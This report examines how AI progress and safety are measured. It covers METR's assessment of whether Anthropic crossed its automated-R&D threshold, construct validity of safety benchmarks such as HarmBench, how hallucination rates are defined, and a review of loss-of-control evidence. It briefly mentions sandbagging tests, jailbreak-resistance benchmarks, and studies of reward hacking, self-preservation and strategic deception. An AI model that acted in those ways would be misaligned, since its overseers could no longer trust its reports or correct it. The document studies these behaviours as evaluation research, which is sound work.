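The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on a common scale, combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95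 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only some of the uncertainty, because it takes the method of analysis as given. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

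The choice of which Anthropic models to include also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

Evaluators must also choose the shape of the fitted curve. In its work on whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI compares several shapes, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and curves that steepen continuously. If progress follows a steepening curve, there is no single earlier rate to double, so the ratio depends on which dates one compares. Anyone using such a ratio also assumes that a one-point gain near the top of the index represents as much progress as one near the bottom. METR noted that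 Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most of the problems, which makes this assumption harder to check.

The policy also requires that automation be a substantial cause. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of it to growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute used to train the final model. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli counts that growth separately and puts AI's share below half.

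How much this matters for the verdict depends on whether less than half counts as "substantially attributable", and Anthropic's policy gives no figure. If a company bought computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit that computing power to AI, since the company might not have bought it otherwise, or to the company's budget.

Outsiders cannot resolve much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For example, METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or details of the forecasts it had seen. It could publish its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed that the redactions existed. Even the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might have narrowed the disagreement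 without ending it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

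METR was right about this, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader would naturally have thought the company was some distance from the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then.

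Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has such a model, is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, but outside reviewers would have had to cover every section if Anthropic had judged that the threshold was crossed and the report was heavily redacted.

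In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

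The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Without the word "expect", Anthropic could have accepted every number in METR's assessment and still said that it had not yet observed a doubling. The August statement, as Brinsa quotes it, concerned the speed-up at the time. It left open whether Anthropic already expected a doubling, and that expectation would have been enough.

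It makes sense to include expectations because it takes a long run of models to establish that progress has doubled, and by then there may be little time left to strengthen security. The 2025 definition similarly covered acceleration that Anthropic had "observed or projected". But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic decides what it expects, and it could change the date on which it meets the threshold by revising an unpublished forecast. In this case, including expectations led Anthropic to declare the threshold met sooner. A company that was more optimistic about its own safety, or had a share sale to protect, could use the same discretion to delay that declaration.

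### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

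This does not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because each company tracked its own models on its own index, and nobody has published a way to convert between them. Anthropic may have sped up more than Google DeepMind did, or the two companies may have treated similar evidence differently. A model that scores above the trend can be the start of a faster trend or an exception, and it usually takes several more models to find out which.

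In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. He may have meant newer models. But both statements could be true of the same models if AI was contributing a great deal while other sources of progress slowed down. Anthropic excluded this case in July, so a company in this position would not have met the threshold under its definition. The company could have met a threshold based on what progress would have been without AI.

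### Same evidence, different verdicts

To isolate the effect of the wording, the table keeps the evidence of autumn 2026 fixed and changes only what the threshold requires. It applies several requirements to Anthropic, most of them taken from some version or reading of the company's policy.

| Requirement | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace all research staff | METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself | No |
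| Researchers are twice as productive | Staff informally report a gain of about 12× | Yes, if they are right |
| Anthropic's models are observed to improve twice as fast | 1.9×, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 | Too close to call |
| Progress doubles with all developers' models included | 1.4× | Probably not |
| AI doubles the pace without help from other factors | About 1.7×, if AI caused 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 | Probably not |
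| Anthropic expects its models to improve twice as fast | Anthropic's own forecast | Yes, according to Anthropic |

The requirement that covers all developers is plausible. The 2025 definition referred to the world's most capable model, whoever made it, and the current one refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying a developer. The pace of the whole industry matters if the concern is that the world will run out of time to prepare, but looking at one company's models makes more sense if the concern is that the company will pull far ahead of everyone able to check its work.

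The 12× figure comes from Cotra, who notes that it fits her own rough estimate of about ten. She starts from four to nine and adds something because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The agreement gives some support to both numbers, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey partly for this reason.

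The middle of the table is so uncertain because of how progress is measured. Even with the wording fixed, METR's estimate for Anthropic could fall on either side of two depending on the analysis. The choice of baseline could also move it across two. The policy compares current progress with progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions", but METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping researchers to some extent. If that help made the baseline 10 percent faster, removing its effect would raise an estimate of 1.9 to about 2.1. METR also considered that progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow, in which case the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

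Some of the change did come from the models. In METR's preferred analysis, the interval lies well above one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the steeper line. Anthropic had earlier reported that its best models gained about 13.6 points a year on its index up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. This was about five months of extra progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend, but it was not Anthropic's most capable model, so it is weak evidence of how fast the best ones were improving. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

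Within days, Anthropic's position went from "may imminently meet" the threshold to having met it. The models can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain the shift. Anthropic did have METR's assessment to consider, and perhaps newer forecasts.

The threshold's name could also mislead people. Anthropic calls it "Automated R&D", and someone who hears that the company has met it could easily conclude that AI now does the research there. Anthropic met it by the other route, an expected acceleration in which people still do essential work. The company would have left much less room for that mistake with a longer statement that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, that the true figure could well be 1.5 or 2.8, and that it expected the pace to reach double.

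## Whether one thing stands behind a safety score

To estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Anyone can compute such a number from any set of tests, even unrelated ones. For example, adding each person's shoe size to their exam mark gives a number that ranks people but doesn't measure any attribute they have. Before treating a safety score as a measure of one attribute, people need reason to think the attribute exists and the score depends on it.

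### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists faced this problem early, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these laws a nomological network. To check a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and see whether the scores match.

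Their example is a test that might measure how prone people are to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That result alone could mean the test measures academic ambition. But suppose the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense a person is (0.45) and with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking (0.55), and hardly at all with social class or career goals. Anxiety would explain this pattern much better than ambition.

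When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the study. Researchers can respond by splitting the concept, for instance by dividing anxiety into several types. Cronbach and Meehl then require fresh data, because the researchers may have shaped the new concept to fit the old results. People who use the test also need to share roughly the same network. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggression and the other that it does not.

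The measurement theorist Michael Kane focused more on how people use a score. On his account, whoever interprets a score should set out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the observed performance to the conclusion or decision. The interpretation is valid if this argument is complete and coherent and its assumptions are plausible. A refusal score could be valid for choosing a school's chatbot but not for predicting whether a model would help a terrorist. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to AI benchmarks in *Measurement to Meaning*. They point out that a benchmark that fails to measure a broad ability can still support a narrower claim.

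Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter standard, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes mercury expand. Correlation is not enough. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both rise with age, but shoe size does not measure reading ability.

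Evaluators can accept Borsboom's definition of validity and still use Cronbach and Meehl's methods to look for it. The choice of account matters more when a score is useful but doesn't reflect a single attribute. Kane's approach allows evaluators to use such a score for a stated purpose, but under Borsboom's definition it is not a valid measure of any one attribute.

### What benchmark makers check

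According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers even in psychology test their constructs with the networks that Cronbach and Meehl recommended. AI researchers have a similar problem. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions were often contested for alignment benchmarks because they deal with ideas such as harmlessness.

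Only 53 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and some of that evidence was thin. In one example, the benchmark's makers suggested that their design better captured what users want. About 35 percent of the articles compared the benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

In 61 percent of cases, the makers described the phenomenon as a composite of several parts. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately, but accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

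The review's experts agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article, with agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which include many safety evaluations.

### The HarmBench audit

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues looked for a single attribute behind HarmBench, a well-known safety benchmark. HarmBench consists of prompts that ask for harmful behaviour, and a model passes an item by refusing. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard averages the HarmBench score with those of four other benchmarks.

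Stewart and colleagues use "harmful refusal" to mean a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. They consider it a strong candidate for a real attribute because developers deliberately train models to refuse. Four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure it, but on three the models passed 92 to 94 percent of items on average, which left too few failures to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the pass rate was 67 percent.

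Their data cover replies from 81 AI models to 398 items. The items are 199 direct requests ("standard"), 99 requests placed in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models had judged each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

To analyse the table they used item response theory, a set of statistical methods that separate the ability of whoever takes a test from the difficulty of its questions. Their main formula is

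P(Y<sub>ij</sub> = 1 | θ<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>, b<sub>j</sub>) = σ( Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>jk</sub>(θ<sub>ik</sub> − b<sub>jk</sub>) ), with k running from 1 to d.

- Y<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if AI model i passes item j and 0 if it fails.
- d is the number of latent dimensions, the unobserved axes along which the AI models differ, and k picks out one of them.
- θ<sub>ik</sub> is the position of AI model i on dimension k. If there is only one dimension, this is its overall tendency to refuse.
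- b<sub>jk</sub> is the difficulty of item j on that dimension.
- a<sub>jk</sub> is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of passing rises with θ<sub>ik</sub>.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which turns any number into a probability.

With one dimension, an AI model whose θ equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of passing. If its θ is one unit higher, the chance is 88 percent on an item with a discrimination of 2 and 62 percent on one with a discrimination of 0.5.

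A single dimension can therefore explain very uneven results. A model may refuse nearly all standard requests but only half of the contextual ones because the contextual ones are harder. A change in the AI models' ranking between groups of items is evidence for a second dimension, as when one model is stricter than another about standard requests but laxer about contextual ones.

Stewart and colleagues hid 20 percent of the results, fitted each version of the formula to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. They repeated this for five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the observed result. Lower is better, and giving every result a probability of 0.5 would score 0.693. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a typical value of p (the geometric mean).

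| Version | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical p |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, discrimination varies by item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, equal discrimination | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three named dimensions (standard, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven named dimensions (areas of harm) | 0.255 | 77% |

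The three named dimensions beat the best single dimension in all five splits, though the typical probability rises by only about five percentage points. The results don't establish how many dimensions there are. Stewart and colleagues prefer three dimensions over seven because three predict almost as well with fewer quantities to estimate.

The figure of 0.470 probably arose because the software failed to find the best fit. A formula that lets discrimination vary could set every discrimination to the same value, so it should fit the training data at least as well as the simpler version. But the fit statistics in the audit imply a training loss of about 0.47 for the flexible version and 0.31 for the simple one. Even when discrimination is equal for all items, which avoids this problem, three dimensions beat one by 0.263 to 0.330.

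Copyright is the dimension most clearly distinct from the rest. AI models' positions on the standard and contextual dimensions correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues give a plausible reason: reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that never learned a song's lyrics cannot supply them, even if it does not refuse the request.

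The copyright items might therefore have caused the whole result, so Stewart and colleagues removed them and compared one dimension with two. Two dimensions again did better in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, which raises the typical probability from about 75 to 76 percent. They say this supports some remaining structure but doesn't establish two distinct attributes. Even that may overstate the evidence, because the one-dimensional version is the kind that fitted so badly on the full set, and a slightly poor fit could explain part of a gap this small.

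### Matching models from different companies

Stewart and colleagues also checked whether it mattered who built a model. If one attribute explains the results, two models with the same amount of it should have the same chance of passing any given item, whichever company built them.

They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, and looked within each band for items that one company's models passed more often. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, they simulated 5,000 tables in which the company had no effect. Thirteen items exceeded the cut-off when they matched models on a single overall score, but only one did when they matched models on separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items. A second statistical method flagged 17 items with the single score and 2 with the separate scores.

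A single score can create such differences by itself. Suppose two models each pass 300 items, but one is strict about copyright and lax about long scenarios, while the other is lax about copyright and strict about long scenarios. Their totals match, so the copyright items will seem to favour the first model's company, even if each item works the same way for both.

But the drop from 13 to 1 does not prove that this happened. Matching models on their copyright scores also removes any real difference in how the two companies handle copyright. Models from one company also share training methods, so 21 OpenAI models provide less information than 21 unrelated ones would, which may have inflated the first count of 13.

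The audit covers one benchmark and the models on one leaderboard, none newer than late 2025. It relies on two AI judges' verdicts and a strict rule that treats a nearly perfect refusal as a failure. HarmBench's original scoring method uses a different classifier and might have produced a different pattern.

### Do tests with the same name agree?

Cronbach and Meehl's approach suggests comparing benchmarks, since two tests of the same attribute should usually rank models alike. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variation in the models' estimated abilities and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77 percent, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

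Their results give more support than the audit does to the idea that harmful refusal is a single attribute. Models' abilities on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with those on SORRY-Bench, a separate refusal test. However, models that did well on both tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The shared attribute may therefore be a general readiness to refuse rather than skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Two other refusal tests fell outside this group: AdvBench grouped with a health benchmark, and Do-Not-Answer with a test of truthfulness.

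Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found similar disagreement on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Within safety groups such as refusal and bias, the benchmarks' rankings of the models were often only weakly correlated, and some correlations were negative. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests.

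Test format also mattered. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, benchmarks agreed more when both used an AI judge, and sharing that format predicted agreement better than measuring the same concept did. Format could also contribute to the gap between HarmBench's standard and contextual items, since the contextual prompts are longer as well as different in kind.

### From "several dimensions" to "no such thing"

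Stewart and colleagues claim that HarmBench's score cannot be read as a measure of harmful refusal alone. Their audit supports this claim, but it does not show that harmful refusal does not exist. Harmful refusal could be a real attribute even though the audit found several dimensions.

The dimensions may share a cause. Speed over 100 metres and speed over 10 kilometres are different abilities, and runners rank differently on them, but general fitness affects both. Standard and contextual refusals have a correlation of 0.785, which is high enough that a common tendency could affect both. Alternatively, the benchmark may mix the attribute with something else, as HarmBench seems to do with memorisation. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the test would then be at fault, and its makers could fix it by scoring the copyright items separately.

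A latent dimension also describes only how the AI models in a sample differ. If every model refused every harmful request, there would be no variation and so no dimension to find, even though the tendency to refuse would be as strong as possible. The three datasets that Stewart and colleagues set aside come close to this case.

Finding exactly one dimension would not have proved that harmful refusal exists, either. A company with a large safety team might train its models separately to refuse requests about weapons, fraud and harassment, and do all three well. Scores in the three areas would rise and fall together across companies, as shoe size and reading ability do across children, even if the models had no single tendency to refuse harmful requests.

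### Causes and composites

All these checks assume that the attribute causes the results, as a fever raises the reading on any thermometer. Some useful scores work the other way round, with the indicators making up the attribute. A poverty index might count whether a household lacks clean water, schooling, electricity or enough food. The household is poor because it lacks these things, and nobody thinks a hidden quantity called poverty causes it to lack them. Desai and colleagues mention a medical example, the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate with one another.

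A doctor can still measure temperature after throwing away one of her three thermometers, but a government that drops clean water from its poverty index changes what counts as poverty. The indicators in such an index may be unrelated, since a village can have a good school and a bad well, so counting how many separate dimensions they measure doesn't show whether the index is good. Its makers have to defend their choice of indicators and weights by what people need and what the index is for.

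Borsboom's definition still applies to the parts of an index. A household's lack of clean water is real and causes its answer to a survey question about water. Nothing beyond the parts causes the total, but a government can still use it to count poor households.

"Dangerous capability" has features of both kinds. A single capability, such as finding flaws in software, is plausibly a cause. If it is a disposition that explains why a model succeeds at many related tasks, evaluators can reasonably expect results on those tasks to correlate, and should worry if they don't. The category as a whole is much more like poverty. The nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023 are grouped by the harm they could do, and a model that is good at cyber-offence need not be good at persuasion. In *DeepSight*'s (2026) tests of severe risks, none of the 14 models was safest on every dimension.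 DeepSeek-R1 did best on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and worst on a test of knowledge useful for weapons.

Testing the model alone cannot establish that a capability is dangerous, because the danger also depends on users and circumstances. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 is far more capable.

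If "dangerous capability" is a composite, evaluators have to choose how to combine its parts, and an average is usually a bad choice. Suppose an attack requires three steps. With one model's help, an attacker has a 90 percent chance of completing each of the first two steps and a 10 percent chance of completing the third. With another model's help, the chance is 50 percent at every step. The first model has the higher average, 63 percent against 50. But if the steps are independent, the attacker's chance of completing all three is about 8 percent with the first model and 12.5 percent with the second.

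When threats are separate, one serious capability is enough to make a model dangerous. A model that could help start a pandemic is no safer because it is bad at persuasion. Evaluators should therefore combine scores according to the threat model, not according to how the scores correlate.

### Clusters held together by a mechanism

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a standard for real kinds that is looser than requiring a single hidden cause but stricter than requiring only that people find the grouping useful. On his view, a kind is real if mechanisms tend to keep a cluster of properties together, even though individual members may lack some of them. He called such kinds homeostatic property clusters, and biological species were one of his main examples. Tigers tend to have stripes, four legs and a diet of meat, but a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Mechanisms such as common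 descent and interbreeding tend to keep a species' properties together, so someone who has seen a few of them in an animal can predict others.

Cronbach and Meehl had allowed for something similar, without requiring a mechanism. They imagined a researcher who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with one another but not with reaction time. She concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then she finds that a block puzzle with mimed instructions also correlates with the first four tests, and she has to reconsider. Her construct is a guess about a cluster that she has only partly sampled, and each new test can count against it.

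By Boyd's standard, refusal of harmful requests could be a real kind even if describing it takes two or three dimensions. The mechanism would be the training that teaches models to refuse. If that training generalises, teaching a model to refuse requests about explosives should also make it refuse more requests about poisons, and undoing the training in one area should weaken refusals in the other. Experiments that test this would be better evidence than more correlations among finished models, because companies could also produce those correlations by training each area separately. Copyright would be at the edge of the cluster, since memorisation partly explains the results there.

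The obvious candidate for the mechanism behind dangerous capabilities is that models trained with more computing power and better methods improve at most things. Their skills in virology, hacking and persuasion therefore tend to rise together, but so do their French and chess. This mechanism can explain why dangerous capabilities arrive together, but not which capabilities count as dangerous, because people decide that according to the harms they fear.

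### Safety scores that follow general capability

If general capability raises so many scores at once, some safety benchmarks may mostly measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They found the direction along which the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks varied most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and used each model's position along it as a capability score. They then correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks, which were all scored so that higher meant safer.

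| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

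For comparison, the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, and warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a gain in capability as progress on safety.

The choice of metric could decide whether a calibration score mostly tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across language models, while another, root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score adds to the calibration error a second quantity that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

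A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits their users. But the correlation undermines the claim that work specifically on safety produced the improvement.

Later research partly supports this. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others in their own groups, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal benchmarks were an exception. In one item from BBQ, a widely used test of bias, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ was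 more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other tests of bias. These findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

Tests of how models behave often show a weaker link. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

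These correlations can be unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to accuracy on safe and unsafe records. It was 0.16 when they scored only how often a model correctly identified harmless records, although this correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models. Anyone who claims that a safety benchmark merely measures capability should therefore specify the metric and models behind the claim.

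A test of dangerous capability can correlate closely with general capability without being flawed, because a model that knows more biology will usually know more of the biology that could be misused. But if general capability predicts the score almost perfectly, evaluators learn little from the separate test, and it is mainly useful for finding exceptions. For instance, if a developer removed virology papers from a model's training data, the model might know much less virology than other models of the same general capability, and evaluators would need a virology test to find out.

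## How a change of definition changes benchmark results

Two evaluators can give the same models the same questions, agree on every mark and still publish opposite rankings if they define hallucination differently. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the answer to the other 8. Model B answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the other 30. Model B has the higher hallucination rate if the rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly (20% against 12%), but model A has the higher rate if only the questions each model failed to answer correctly are counted (60% against 40%).

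| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 12 of 100 = 12% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| questions the model tried to answer | 12 of 92 = 13% | 20 of 70 = 29% |
| questions it did not answer correctly | 12 of 20 = 60% | 20 of 50 = 40% |

Model A hallucinates on a smaller share of all questions, but on a larger share of the questions it did not get right. The first figure is useful to someone who relies on a model for facts and wants to know how often it will give a false answer. The second is useful to someone studying what a model does when it doesn't know the right answer.

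### Guessing and knowing

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses the definition that favours model B. In its factual recall benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8 percent. Its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, too few to store many facts, so it probably gets its low rate by declining most questions.

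Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy on the benchmark (79 percent) and the best net score (67). The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answers about 12 percent of all questions wrongly, which is about 57 percent of the questions it does not get right (12 out of 21). Its results therefore look much like model A's, and people could report its hallucination rate as either 12 percent or 57 percent.

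Gemini 3 Pro's results caused the same confusion in late 2025. The Decoder reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 88 percent, although Artificial Analysis also found that it answered more factual questions correctly than its rivals. The rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 54 percent of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88 percent of the rest, or about 40 percent of all questions. The Decoder explained that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance.

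Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience*, object that many tests reward guessing. If a test penalizes a wrong answer no more than a blank, a model should always guess. With the net score, a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose model A correctly answers one of the eight questions it used to decline. It still gives 12 wrong answers, but the number of questions it doesn't get right falls from 20 to 19, so its rate rises from 60 to 63 percent. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the net score next to the rate, which helps, but people often quote the rate alone.

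### Levels, rankings and trends

A change of definition can shift the level of every score without affecting much else. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. The firm warned readers that this "reflects the dataset change, not model regression". The rise in the US census count of multiracial people was largely a shift of this kind. Such a shift does little harm if everyone compares scores from the same version of a benchmark, but it can change which models score above a fixed threshold.

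A reversed ranking is more serious. It can't happen if the new score always rises when the old one does, so it shows that the two scores depend on different things. In the invented example, one rate depends heavily on how much a model knows and the other on how readily it guesses. In the HarmBench audit, models' rankings on refusing direct requests were only loosely related to their rankings on copyright.

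A change of definition can also reverse a trend. If model B were last year's version of a product and model A this year's, the company could truthfully announce that hallucinations had fallen from 20 to 12 percent, even though they had risen from 40 to 60 percent under a critic's definition.

A change of definition can also make a trend look faster or slower without reversing it. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. Correct answers in programming and mathematics are easy to check automatically, which makes these fields good targets for training. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of older results, so an acceleration there could have gone unnoticed. "AI progress has accelerated" may therefore be true in one sense of "capability" but not in another. The dispute over whether Anthropic's progress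 had doubled arose for a similar reason.

### How stricter scoring can produce a firmer verdict

Definitions also matter when researchers draw one conclusion from many studies. Uuk and colleagues' review of evidence on loss of control covered eight properties: agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness, strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training).

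They marked each study's construct validity, content validity (coverage of the whole property) and external validity (relevance to real use) as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". If most marks were "caution", they labelled the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found. If most were "reasonable", the label was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

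Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies. They would call a property highly implausible only if at least one study supported that label and no study found even weak evidence for the property. On situational awareness, the study with the best methods found evidence against the property, while two others found evidence for it but could not rule out memorisation. Uuk and colleagues rated the property "weakly implausible".

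Stricter scoring hardened this verdict to "highly implausible", which is surprising at first because stricter standards should make people less confident. The rules may explain the result. Under strict scoring, the two favourable studies can drop to "speculative", leaving no evidence to offset the strong unfavourable study. Generous scoring rates the favourable studies higher and could have changed the verdict to "weakly plausible". The conclusion can therefore reverse without any change to the experiments.

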